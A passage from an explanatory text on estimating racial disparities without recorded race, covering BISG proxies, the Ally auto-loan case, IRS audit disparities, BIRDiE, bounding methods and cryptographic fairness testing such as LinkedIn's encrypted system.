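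Xin and colleagues emphasise that misclassification shrinks disparities towards the majority group, but this describes only the effect of mixing the groups. Their proof that it must shrink the overall variation between groups also assumes that about as many Black voters are labelled white as the reverse. They call the two counts, 140,072 and 82,036, "comparatively balanced", although the first is 71% larger. Real premiums also depend on credit and driving records, which can differ between neighbours of different races, so an insurer's own error might not have the same sign.

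Mortgage studies also disagree about the direction of the error. According to Xin and colleagues, Zhang found in 2018 that regressions on BISG-assigned race tended to overstate gaps. Voicu later found that they could understate gaps, depending on how the analyst used the proxy. Greenwald and colleagues found that BISG understated gaps in loan approvals compared with race as judged from photographs.

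### The dispute over Ally Bank

The best-known use of BISG in law enforcement was the case against Ally, which bought car loans from dealers. Ally set a minimum interest rate for each borrower and let the dealer add a markup. In December 2013, the CFPB and the Department of Justice ordered Ally to pay $80 million in damages and $18 million in penalties, after concluding that more than 235,000 Black, Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers had paid higher markups than similar white borrowers. The average gaps were 29 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for Black borrowers, 20 for Hispanic borrowers and 22 for Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers. Ally did not admit these findings, and no court tested them.

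Nobody had recorded the borrowers' race, so both the gaps and the number of victims were estimates. *Fair Lending* (Baines and Courchane, 2014), a study for the lenders' trade association, argued that errors in BISG probably inflated the disparities, and that the agencies should have controlled for more business factors, such as the local market, the month of the loan, and whether the car was new. The objection about controls would apply even if every borrower had reported their race. A report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2015) made a related point, noting that buyers negotiate the loan together with the car's price and the trade-in. According to the law firm Goodwin's *House Republicans Level Another Blow at CFPB's Auto Lending Policies* (2016), the staff also thought 235,000 victims was likely an overestimate.

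The trade magazine F&I and Showroom reported that an 80% cut-off correctly identified Black people less than 25% of the time when Baines and Courchane tested BISG on mortgage data. This figure is presumably recall, which the CFPB put at 39% in its mortgage sample. Whether low recall makes a measured gap too large depends on how outcomes differ between the people the cut-off misses and those it finds. Baines and Courchane recommended a 70% cut-off for older loans. This would make sense for deciding whom to pay, but stricter cut-offs exaggerated the measured gap more in Chen and colleagues' mortgage data.

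Paying the victims was harder than estimating their number. In the two-cell example, the lender can work out that exactly 240 applicants are Black, but if it pays everyone in cell H, it pays 40 white people and misses 80 Black people. The CFPB had the same problem, according to internal slides quoted in *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy, Part II* (2016), a partisan but detailed account by the House Financial Services Committee's Republican staff. CFPB staff calculated that they would have to set the probability cut-off as low as 30 to 40% to identify as many people as the estimated number of victims. They also considered paying everyone in proportion to their probability of belonging to a minority group, which would have sent money to many white borrowers.

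The CFPB had letters sent to 201,212 people with at least a 95% probability of not being white, who would receive a payment unless they opted out, and 0.46% opted out. Another 218,457 people, with probabilities of 50 to 95%, had to return a form stating that they were eligible, and 48% did. This produced 235,319 eligible accounts, almost exactly the number announced two years earlier. A CFPB official told the committee's staff that the result "validated the proxy methodology".

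It was weak validation because the total depended on the cut-offs and on how many people returned a form, and most people in the first group did not have to confirm anything. Even a perfect count would not have confirmed the gap in markups. In the two-cell table, the weighted estimator counts exactly 240 Black applicants in all three cases but estimates the gap correctly in only one.

In 2018 Congress disapproved the CFPB's guidance on car loans, but that did not settle whether dealers had discriminated. Butler, Mayer and Weston, in *Racial Discrimination in the Auto Loan Market*, combined credit bureau records with data on borrowers and reported evidence of discrimination. A 2023 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago also found that Black borrowers paid higher rates and attributed this to dealer prejudice. That article estimated race mainly from names and addresses, so it is not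 an independent check on the method used against Ally.

### Advertising audits that miss a skew

Outside auditors test whether advertising platforms show job or housing adverts to some groups more than others. They typically run two adverts at the same time for the same audience and compare who sees each one. Both adverts face the same competition from other advertisers, so any difference in who sees them comes from the platform's algorithm. The platform reports only totals, so the auditor needs to know the race of the people in the audience beforehand.

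Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, calculated what happens if the auditor uses BISG to build the audience. Their example audience has 30,000 people, half Black and half white, and 6.5% of them see the second advert. For the first advert, the algorithm cuts the rate for Black people by 13% and raises it for white people by 13%. With true labels, 848 Black and 1,102 white people see the first advert, so 43% of its viewers are Black, compared with 50% for the second. This 7-point difference has a test statistic of 4.07, above the 1.64 needed for statistical significance.

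With a 50% cut-off on North Carolina voters, however, only about half of the people BISG labelled Black were Black, and 14% of those it labelled white were also Black. The auditor would count 976 "Black" and 1,065 "white" viewers of the first advert. The measured difference would shrink to about 2 points, with a test statistic of 1.39, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that there was no significant skew.

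Imana and colleagues proved that inferred labels always understate the skew in their model, and they proposed a correction based on known error rates. Their simulations used real error rates but invented adverts. A larger audience or a higher cut-off reduced the range of skews that the uncorrected test missed. With an audience of 10,000, it missed reductions of about 8% to 26% in delivery to Black people.

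A higher cut-off improved the estimates in these simulations but worsened them in the mortgage data. Imana and colleagues assumed that the algorithm treats people according to their true race, as in the second case in the two-cell table. Under that assumption, more accurate labels always bring the estimate closer to the truth. If an algorithm responds to where people live, the labels could exaggerate the skew. Imana and colleagues also recommend closely examining the systems platforms use to correct skew for the same error. Meta, for example, introduced a system in 2023 that used BISG, with a 50% cut-off, to even out who sees adverts for housing, jobs and credit.

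### Checks that reveal trouble

An auditor can repeat the thresholded estimate at several cut-offs, such as 50%, 70% and 90%, and report how many people each cut-off excludes. If the gap changes substantially, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of cut-off. A stable gap is less informative because it can still be wrong. In the two-cell example, every cut-off from 50% to 80% gives the same estimate, which is wrong in all three cases.

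Comparing the thresholded and weighted estimates is also useful, but the true gap may not lie between them. In the second case it is above both, and in the third it is below both. The two estimates can also agree and both be wrong. Suppose the lender approves 56% of Black applicants and 76% of white applicants in cell H, and 42% and 62% in cell L. Each cell has an overall approval rate of 60%, so both estimates are zero, although the true gap is 11.4 points.

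A sample of people whose race is known allows a stronger test. A bank that also offers mortgages could hide the reported race of its mortgage applicants, estimate the approval gap from their names and addresses, and compare the result with the true gap. The error may differ for credit cards, though, because the reasons for unequal approval may differ.

The bank should also compare the approval rates of Black and white applicants in the sample who have similar estimated probabilities of being Black. If the white applicants are approved more often and the probabilities are accurate, Chen and colleagues' formula implies that the weighted estimate is too low, so a bank that measures a gap of 8.6 points should expect the true gap to be larger.

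## Bounding the disparity or correcting the estimate

A lender that approves 54% of applicants in cell H and 68% in cell L gets a weighted gap of 8.6 points between white and Black applicants. Without further assumptions, the true gap could be anything from 48.5 points in favour of white applicants to 17.3 points in favour of Black applicants. To narrow that range, the lender needs a better proxy or an assumption about how race, surname and place affect its decisions.

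### The smallest and largest possible gap

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, treat the problem as combining two datasets. The lender's files contain decisions and proxies but not race, the census contains race and proxies but not decisions, and nobody can match individuals across the two. They proved that the datasets are consistent with more than one value of the disparity unless the proxy perfectly predicts either race or the outcome. This ambiguity would remain even with data on infinitely many applicants.

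The data do, however, set bounds, the smallest and largest disparities consistent with them. In cell H, 160 of the 200 applicants are Black, and the lender approved 108 people and refused 92. It must have approved at least 68 Black applicants, because it refused only 92 people, and at most 108, the total it approved. In cell L, the lender refused 256 people and only 80 applicants are Black, so it could have approved none of the Black applicants or all of them.

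In general, if p is the Black share of a cell and q is its approval rate, then

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(Black and approved | cell) ≤ min(p, q).

Across all cells, the lender approved between 68 and 188 of its 240 Black applicants, or 28.3% to 78.3%. The remaining approvals went to white applicants, so their approval rate is 76.8% if 68 Black applicants were approved and 61.1% if 188 were. The white rate minus the Black rate is therefore between −17.3 and 48.5 points, and every value in that range is equally consistent with the lender's files. The averaging method in *Beyond Internal Data*, described earlier, picks a single value from a range like this one, which helps explain why its individual estimates could be so far off.

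The uncertainty in each cell equals the smallest of four counts: Black applicants, white applicants, approvals and refusals. The smallest counts are the 40 white applicants in H and the 80 Black applicants in L, so 120 approvals could belong to either race. A better proxy reduces this uncertainty by dividing applicants into cells where nearly everyone has the same race or gets the same decision. Suppose the lender also knows surnames and sorts them into two types, one much more common among Black people. Suppose it also approves 50% of Black and 70% of white applicants everywhere, so the true gap is 20 points.

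| | Black | White | Approved | Possible Black approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell H, surname more common among Black people | 140 | 10 | 77 of 150 | 67 to 77 |
| Cell H, other surnames | 20 | 30 | 31 of 50 | 1 to 20 |
| Cell L, surname more common among Black people | 70 | 20 | 49 of 90 | 29 to 49 |
| Cell L, other surnames | 10 | 700 | 495 of 710 | 0 to 10 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 652 of 1,000 | 97 to 156 |

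The gap now lies between 0.3 and 32.6 points. The range is still wide, but the lender can conclude that it approves white applicants more often, without assuming anything about why.

Real proxies are often less informative. In Kallus and colleagues' study of mortgage lending, location and income gave wide bounds. Adding a mild assumption that outcomes vary smoothly with income narrowed the income-based bounds only slightly. Genetic data, which predicts race very well, gave much narrower bounds in their study of doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

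Stronger assumptions narrow the bounds further. If the lender is confident that neither cell favours Black applicants over their white neighbours, the gap in the original two-cell table is between 8.6 points (the weighted estimate) and 48.5 points. If it is confident that Black and white approval rates within a cell differ by at most 10 points, the gap is between 2.9 and 14.3 points. The second range excludes the true gap of 20 points because the assumption is false in this example.

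### The regression estimator

The regression estimator regresses the outcome on the estimated probability of group membership and uses the slope as the estimate of the disparity. The probability of being Black is 0.8 in cell H and 0.1 in cell L, a difference of 0.7, and the approval rate is 14 percentage points lower in H. A line through the two cells falls by 14 / 0.7 = 20 percentage points as the probability rises from 0 to 1, so the estimated gap is 20 percentage points.

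This estimate is correct if approval depends only on race, because each cell's approval rate then changes linearly with its Black share. If approval instead depends only on the cell, with the lender approving 50% in H and 70% in L regardless of race, the estimator wrongly attributes the whole difference to race and gives 20 / 0.7 = 28.6 points, more than twice the true gap.

| What approval depends on | True gap | Weighted estimate | Regression estimate |
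|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cell (H 50%, L 70%) | 12.3 | 12.3 | 28.6 |
| Only race (Black 50%, white 70%) | 20.0 | 8.6 | 20.0 |
| Both, in the same direction (H: Black 45%, white 55%; L: Black 60%, white 70%) | 19.2 | 13.5 | 31.4 |
| Both, in opposite directions (H: Black 50%, white 40%; L: Black 80%, white 70%) | 8.4 | 14.1 | 32.9 |

In the first three rows, the true gap lies between the two estimates or equals one of them. In the last row it is smaller than both. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, worked out when the two estimates bracket the truth. With Y and B as before, let b be the estimated probability of being Black and D the true disparity, here the Black rate minus the rate for everyone else. If the probabilities are correct and the sample is large, then

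weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

regression estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b).

The first covariance is positive if, among people with the same estimated probability, Black people have the higher outcome rate. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, the outcome rate rises with the estimated probability. If both are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the regression estimate is too high. If both are negative, the errors are reversed, and in either case the true disparity lies between the two estimates. If the covariances have opposite signs, both estimates err in the same direction, as in the last row.

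If the probabilities are correct, the weighted estimate always equals the regression estimate multiplied by Var(b)/Var(B), which is 0.43 in all four rows. This ratio measures only how well the proxy separates the groups, so the distance between the estimates is not evidence that they bracket the true disparity. To learn the signs of the covariances, an analyst needs some people whose race is known, or a good argument about how the outcome arises.

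### Racial disparities in US tax audits

Elzayn and colleagues used this approach to study whom the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits. The researchers, some of whom worked at the Treasury and the IRS, had about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the roughly 780,000 audits that followed. The IRS does not collect data on race, so they used BIFSG to estimate each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood.

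General bounds like those Kallus and colleagues derived were almost useless here, because they could not establish whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others. The cell calculation suggests this was because the IRS audited only about one return in 200, so in many neighbourhoods all or none of the audited taxpayers could have been Black.

To check the covariance conditions, the researchers matched tax records to North Carolina voter files, which gave them the self-reported race of about 2.5 million taxpayers. Both covariances were positive and statistically significant. Black taxpayers were audited more often than others with the same estimated probability, and within each race, audits became more common as the estimated probability rose. Voter files from six other states gave similar results, although fewer records matched.

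North Carolina is not representative of the country, so the researchers could not apply the disparity measured there to the whole country. They needed to assume only that each of the two covariances has the same sign elsewhere as in North Carolina, which is much weaker than assuming that the disparity is equal.

The weighted estimator gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The regression estimator gave a gap of 1.34 points. The two estimates imply that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The statistical margins of error were tiny, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from not knowing each taxpayer's race.

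Much of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers. The IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants, so the disparity can't be fully explained by Black taxpayers claiming the credit more often and the IRS auditing claimants heavily. In the researchers' main breakdown, differences among claimants accounted for 70 to 73% of the total gap, though other reasonable breakdowns gave figures from 32 to 83%.

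Among taxpayers who did not claim the credit, the estimated gap was only 0.10 to 0.18 points, and the upper figure is unreliable. The researchers could not determine the sign of the second covariance for this group, and in the North Carolina sample the true gap was slightly larger than the regression estimate. A condition that holds for a whole population can fail within part of it, so an auditor needs to check it for each subgroup.

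### Why the IRS audited Black claimants more

The IRS selected EITC returns for audit mostly by an automated process, and race was not an input. Black claimants were more likely to have underreported their taxes by large amounts, but this did not explain the gap, because the IRS audited them more often than other claimants who had underreported by similar amounts.

The researchers then simulated other ways of choosing whom to audit. They used nearly 72,000 audits from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had chosen at random for research, because ordinary audit records show errors only on returns that the IRS had already selected. They restricted the simulations to EITC claimants, ranked the returns by different measures, and "audited" the top 1.45%, the actual audit rate for claimants in 2014. The table gives weighted estimates of the results.

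| Returns selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, if known in advance | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest total underreporting, if known in advance | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The disparity reversed when the target changed from overclaimed credits to all unpaid tax, and the pattern was the same with the regression estimator. Overclaimed credits often come from claiming a child who does not meet the rules, an error that was more common on Black claimants' returns. The largest amounts of unpaid tax, however, came mostly from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black.

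Government documents describe the main EITC audit programme as a search for overclaimed credits, and the simulation that targeted overclaimed credits produced audit rates close to the actual ones. The IRS keeps the details of its method secret, so the evidence that this target caused much of the disparity is circumstantial, though strong.

Prediction errors seem to have widened the gap. Selecting by predicted overclaims produced a gap about 60% larger than selecting by actual overclaims. One possible reason is that the IRS checks claims against birth records, which were more often missing the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

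Changing the target while auditing the same number of claimants would cost the IRS nearly ten times as much, although the additional unpaid tax found would exceed the additional cost. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. With a fixed staff, the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants.

### What the IRS changed

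In a September 2023 letter to Congress, then IRS commissioner Werfel (2023) wrote that internal work had confirmed the study's general findings. He promised far fewer postal audits of refundable credits and said the IRS had already changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. The agency also planned to pilot two new ways of selecting EITC returns for audit and to publish the results.

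The IRS kept the first promise. According to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the division responsible for most EITC audits started 86,521 in fiscal year 2024, down from 183,607 the year before. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing parental records, though fathers' details were still missing more often for Black and Hispanic families. One of the pilots tests the study's suggestion to focus on business income.

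Halving the number of audits means fewer Black taxpayers are audited, but does not by itself make selection more equal. If the IRS had halved the audit rates for both groups of claimants in 2014, the gap would have fallen from about 2 percentage points to about 1, but the rate for Black claimants would still have been 2.9 times the rate for others. In May 2025, it was still unknown whether the new model lowers this ratio. The IRS had no results from either pilot, and the inspector general criticised it for having no goal for reducing the disparity. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) could not assess whether the changes would work either.

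The IRS plans to estimate the race of audited taxpayers with BIFSG once most of the audits have closed. It should then check the covariance conditions again. They held under the old selection method, but using a model to find different mistakes could change the sign of either covariance.

### Using surnames to correct the estimate

McCartan and colleagues developed Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), which gives a single estimate instead of a range. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share any other characteristics included in the model. For example, white people named Smith and white people named Thomas in the same county are assumed to be equally likely to register as Democrats. Unlike the weighted estimator, BIRDiE allows for race itself to affect the outcome.

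The surname table above shows how this helps. Let x be the approval rate for Black applicants in cell L and y the rate for white applicants. If surname makes no difference once race is known, both types of surname have the same x and y:

70x + 20y = 49

10x + 700y = 495.

The only solution is x = 50% and y = 70%, which are the true rates. The same calculation works in cell H, and combining the cells gives the true gap of 20 points. With these surnames, the weighted estimate would have been 14.9 points.

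The method compares different surnames within the same place, so it also works if the lender treats places differently. It would give the correct gap in all four rows of the earlier comparison, including the one where the weighted and regression estimates were both too high.

Real data contain thousands of surnames, so there are many more equations than unknowns. The simplest version finds the best fit by least squares separately in each place, then averages each group's results according to where its members live. In places with few people, this can produce impossible estimates, such as a negative approval rate. BIRDiE uses a statistical model that keeps every rate between 0 and 100% and can share information across places. The model also updates each person's race probabilities using their outcome, and applying the weighted estimator to these updated probabilities gives the BIRDiE estimate.

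A lender can use the same method for equalised odds if it knows who would repay. It treats each combination of decision and repayment as a separate outcome, estimates how common each one is by race, and calculates the true-positive rates from these estimates. The surname assumption must then hold for repayment as well as approval.

McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on North Carolina voters, using party registration as the outcome. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than white voters to register as Democrats.

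| Method | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race | 54.6 |
| Weighted estimator | 16.8 |
| Thresholded estimator | 26.5 |
| BIRDiE | 48.8 to 48.9 |

BIRDiE removed about 85% of the weighted estimator's error using the same race probabilities. The least-squares version did nearly as well with county-level data. The result is impressive, but party registration is a favourable test. The weighted estimator does worst when Black and white neighbours belong to different parties, as they often do, and voters are not assigned to a party because of their surname.

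Even here, the surname assumption was not exactly true. The researchers sorted surnames into nine groups by likely origin and found small differences in party registration between them after accounting for race and place. Including these groups in the model had little effect on the estimated registration rates, changing them by 1 percentage point on average and 3.6 at most. An auditor can run the same check without any race labels.

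The researchers then used BIRDiE to estimate who benefits from the tax deduction for home mortgage interest, which the IRS could not determine directly. Their sample was a random 10% of 2019 returns, or about 17 million.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share claiming the deduction | 10.6% | 6.5% | 4.6% | 12% |
| Average deduction among claimants | $13,500 | $9,700 | $13,000 | $17,300 |

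Lower home ownership could explain why fewer Black than white taxpayers claimed the deduction. It could not fully explain the Hispanic rate, which was 2.5 percentage points lower than the share with mortgages would suggest. Unlike the party estimates, these figures can't be checked against self-reported race. Surnames could be related to claiming the deduction even within a racial category, because they can reflect national origin, and the category "Asian" includes groups with quite different incomes.

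### When name-based discrimination breaks BIRDiE

BIRDiE can be badly wrong if the decision-maker reacts to the surname itself. Suppose a loan officer in cell L never learns applicants' race, but approves 50% of people with surnames more common among Black people and 70% of everyone else. The officer then approves 42 of the 80 Black applicants and 500 of the 720 white applicants, so the true gap is 16.9 points. BIRDiE's equations become 70x + 20y = 45 and 10x + 700y = 497, which give a gap of 26.2 points.

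The method exaggerates the gap because it assumes that surname matters only as a sign of race. It therefore attributes the low approval rate among people with these surnames to race, without accounting for the 20 white people whom the officer also treats worse and the 10 Black people whom the officer does not treat worse. The weighted estimator gives exactly 16.9 points because Black and white applicants with the same type of surname have the same approval rate.

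McCartan and colleagues make the same point about hiring. A manager who reads applications without knowing anyone's race may still respond to names and addresses. The weighted estimator is then appropriate if the race probabilities are based on everything the manager saw. If the employer removes the names first, the surname assumption becomes more plausible.

### Choosing an estimator

The choice depends on how the decision is made, which an organisation usually knows more about than it knows about its applicants' race.

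For an automated model, the lender can add the model's own inputs to the proxy. Two applicants with identical inputs get the same decision whatever their race, so the weighted estimator would have no error if the lender knew the correct probability of each race for every combination of inputs. Names and addresses alone do not give these probabilities, so the lender would need outside data, such as mortgage files, that record race together with income, debts and the other inputs. It would also have to assume that race and these inputs are related in the same way among its own applicants. Adding only some of the inputs may reduce the error, but is not guaranteed to.

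BIRDiE is a better choice if the lender cannot get such data and its model never uses names. The lender should still check whether surnames are correlated with something else that affects approval, such as how recently a family immigrated, which affects the length of its credit history. If staff see the names, or meet applicants in person and respond to both name and race, neither BIRDiE nor the weighted estimator is reliable.

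| What is credible | What to use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People with the same proxy information have the same outcome rate, whatever their race | Weighted estimator | One estimate |
| People of the same race have the same outcome rate, whatever their estimated probability | Regression estimator | One estimate |
| Both covariances have the same sign | Weighted and regression estimators together | A range, often narrow enough to be useful |
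| Surname does not matter among people of the same race, place and other characteristics | BIRDiE | One estimate |
| None of these | Bounds | A range, often wide |

All five methods also need accurate race probabilities. The lender can check these and the covariances on a small sample of people whose race is known, even if that sample is too unusual to measure the disparity directly. If the lender has no such sample and two assumptions seem equally plausible, it should report both estimates. The first two rows of the table can give estimates as different as 8.6 and 20 points from the same files, and choosing the smaller one for convenience would be hard to defend.

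The thresholded estimator is not in the table because none of these assumptions is enough to make it correct.

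## Computing a disparity without revealing anyone's group

Every estimator so far requires linking each person's decision to their group label or race probabilities. But one organisation, or one team in a company, may hold the decisions while another holds the group data, and they may be unable or unwilling to share them. Secure multiparty computation, a family of cryptographic protocols, lets them calculate each group's approval rate without either seeing the other's data.

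### Adding secret numbers

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe want to know how many of them belong to group B without revealing who does. Ana and Chloe belong to it, so their secret numbers are 1, and Ben's is 0. Each person splits their number into three shares that add up to it once the hundreds are dropped from the sum. They pick two of the shares at random from 0 to 99, then choose the third to give the correct sum. Each person keeps one share and gives one to each of the others.

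| | Share for Ana | Share for Ben | Share for Chloe | Total, ignoring hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's number | 37 | 85 | 79 | 1 |
| Ben's number | 62 | 14 | 24 | 0 |
| Chloe's number | 8 | 51 | 42 | 1 |
| Sum, ignoring hundreds | 7 | 50 | 45 | 2 |

Each person adds up the shares they hold and announces the total. The three totals (7, 50 and 45) add up to 102, which is 2 modulo 100, so two people belong to group B. Ben holds 85 as his share of Ana's number and learns nothing from it, because 85 is equally likely whether her number is 0 or 1.

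Ben can still work out Ana's group. He knows the total is 2 and his own number is 0, so Ana and Chloe must both belong to group B. Secret sharing hides the inputs to a calculation but not what people can deduce from the answer, so it protects people only when many more than three take part.

### Calculating with encrypted records

Additive homomorphic encryption lets someone add up numbers they cannot read. In the Paillier scheme, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of the sum of the originals. With a toy key (real keys are hundreds of digits long), 2 might become 158 and 3 might become 28. The product of 158 and 28 is 4,424, which leaves a remainder of 149 when divided by 225, a number derived from the public key. The holder of the secret key decrypts 149 to 5. Anyone can also multiply an encrypted number by a number they know, by raising the encryption to that power. For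 example, 158 cubed leaves a remainder of 62 when divided by 225, and 62 decrypts to 3 × 2 = 6.

The weighted estimator uses these two operations to multiply each decision by a race probability and add up the results. Only the final division has to happen outside the encryption.

The parties also have to match their records without swapping customer lists. They can do this with commutative encryption, which gives the same result whichever party encrypts first. Suppose a customer's number is 5, and each party encrypts it by raising it to a secret power and taking the remainder after division by 23. If the bank's power is 3 and the auditor's is 7, the bank turns 5 into 10 and the auditor turns 10 into 14. If the auditor goes first, it turns 5 into 17 and the bank turns 17 into 14. Two records with the same doubly encrypted number therefore belong to the same customer, and with realistic keys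 neither party can undo the other's encryption.

### A regulator and a company share the work

In *Blind Justice*, Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018) brought these methods to fairness testing. An earlier proposal had people entrust their group labels to a third party, which could misuse them or lose them to hackers. *Blind Justice* instead has each user split their label into two shares, each a random number on its own, and send one to the company and the other to a regulator.

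The company and the regulator can then jointly check a model for fairness, train a model under a fairness limit, or verify that a decision came from the approved model. Neither sees anyone's group label, and the regulator never sees the model. When the regulator approves a model, it receives only a hash, a short fingerprint from which it cannot reconstruct the model. If an applicant disputes a refusal, the company must submit its model again under encryption, and the protocol compares the fingerprints and recalculates the decision. A company that has secretly switched models is caught only if someone challenges a decision for which the two models give different results.

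The fairness criterion is the lower group approval rate divided by the higher one, which is 57% in the worked table (40% / 70%). To reduce computation, the protocol instead limits the covariance between the group label and the model's score before the cut-off. This only approximates the criterion, because two groups can have the same average score but different approval rates.

Checking a model took less than a second on a laptop. Training took from 1 minute for 512 records to 111 minutes for 65,536, several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary training. These times exclude some one-off preparation. The protocol handled only logistic regression, and approximated its smooth curve with straight lines. Accuracy was mostly close to that of a conventional method, but on criminal-justice data with seven sensitive attributes, one of which had only 10 positive cases, the models tended to give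 everyone the same prediction.

The privacy guarantee also assumes that the company and the regulator follow the protocol and never pool their shares. If they pool them, they can recover each user's label by adding that user's two shares together.

*Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) describes a later system for monitoring recruitment software in use, in which the employer runs the calculation with a trusted third party instead of a regulator. Candidates can volunteer their attributes to the third party, which splits each answer into shares and stores only the shares. If a candidate declines, the third party enters −1, which the calculation ignores. A regulator no longer has to join every test, but candidates must trust the third party with their answers before it splits them, whereas users in Kilbertus and colleagues' design split their own answers.

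### How LinkedIn's system works

LinkedIn routinely uses encrypted computation to test its ranking models for racial bias in the US. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of the system, and *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports on it in production.

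Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race in its voluntary survey. The company tried to correct statistically for who had answered, but the corrected estimates had the right sign and an unreliable size, and each AI system would have needed its own correction. It also rejected guessing members' race from the groups they associate with, because it did not want to assign anyone a race. Another option was to store the survey answers with random errors added, but that would have created a permanent table that deliberately listed the wrong race for some members. LinkedIn chose to calculate BISG probabilities from surname and ZIP code afresh for each test, combine them with the survey answers, and delete everything about individuals afterwards.

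Two teams take part. The responsible AI team holds member numbers and race probabilities, and the product team holds member numbers, model scores and outcomes. They proceed as follows:

1. The AI team encrypts its member numbers with commutative encryption and its race probabilities with an ordinary key, sends both to the product team, and deletes the originals.
2. The product team adds its own encryption to the member numbers, shuffles the records so that the AI team cannot recognise them by position, and returns them.
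3. The product team also sends its own member numbers, encrypted once, with its test results under homomorphic encryption.
4. The AI team encrypts those member numbers a second time, matches the two files, and deletes the numbers. It then decrypts the race probabilities, which now sit next to results it cannot read.
5. For each racial group, the AI team multiplies every encrypted result by the probability of belonging to that group and adds up the products. The product team decrypts the totals.

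For example, take three members whose probabilities of being Black are 0.68, 0.09 and 0.80, and suppose the model approves the first two. The encryption handles only whole numbers, so the AI team multiplies the probabilities by 100. The weighted number of approvals is 68 + 9 = 77 and the weighted number of members is 68 + 9 + 80 = 157, so the estimated approval rate for Black members is 77/157, or about 49%. The AI team cannot divide encrypted numbers, so it multiplies both totals by the same random number, say 37, and sends the results, 2,849 and 5,809, to the product team to divide. The product team decrypts them and divides the first by the second, and the 37 cancels.

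This mask hides the original totals less well than Osoba and colleagues state. The greatest common divisor of 2,849 and 5,809 is 37, so the product team can divide both numbers by 37 and recover 77 and 157. If the original totals had a common factor, the team would recover them only up to that factor. Since these are totals for a whole group, the leak should matter little in a large test.

The AI team uses the bootstrap to estimate how much a result could vary by chance. It draws a new sample of the same size from the encrypted table, with some rows repeated and others left out, and recalculates the totals. It typically does this 1,000 times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. LinkedIn counts a disparity as significant if the intervals for different groups do not overlap.

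Despite the encryption, the 2024 version matched and tested two files of 1 million records in about 8 minutes on a computing cluster, and two files of 20 million in under an hour. Testing and debugging the system, however, cost at least ten times as much as for comparable software that doesn't involve separate parties, partly because nobody can inspect the intermediate results.

### Noise in the survey answers

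Before each test, LinkedIn randomly changes some of the survey answers to satisfy differential privacy, which limits what an output reveals about any one person. The limit depends on a number called epsilon (ε). Changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. LinkedIn applies the guarantee to each answer separately, with ε = 4.5. With six racial categories, it replaces an answer with one of the other five with probability

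5 / (e^4.5 + 5) = 5 / (90.0 + 5) = 5.3%.

This is weak protection on its own. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 10% chance that a member is Black and then sees "Black" in the altered record. The odds rise 90-fold, from 1:9 to 10:1, which raises the chance to 91%. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that ε is high, and rely mainly on encryption, quick deletion and rules about who may run a test.

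The changes distort the smallest groups most. If 1% of respondents are Native American, just over half of the answers in that category after the changes will come from other people, because about 1% of everyone else moves into it. In 2024, Badrinarayanan and colleagues still listed correcting the results for this noise as future work. LinkedIn also lowers any probability above 82.5%, so that nobody can identify survey answers by their certainty. Even an accurate answer therefore counts only partly towards the person's own group, which tends to blur differences between groups.

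### What LinkedIn's tests found

LinkedIn compared three versions of BISG with the survey answers. Adding first names to surnames and ZIP codes did not meaningfully improve the results. Using first names and surnames without ZIP codes gave slightly better probabilities overall but worse ones for smaller groups, so the company kept the basic version. The comparison covers only people who chose to answer, and they seem to differ from other members. An analysis of survey respondents put 35% of white members and 33% of Black members in senior roles, while the encrypted system's method gave 23% and 22% for a random sample of US members.

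The first production test examined a system that ranks LinkedIn members. It compared members ranked next to each other to see whether the lower-ranked person often turned out to be more relevant, and whether this depended on race. To get enough pairs, LinkedIn combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and everyone else into another. The test found no significant under-ranking or over-ranking in the top six positions.

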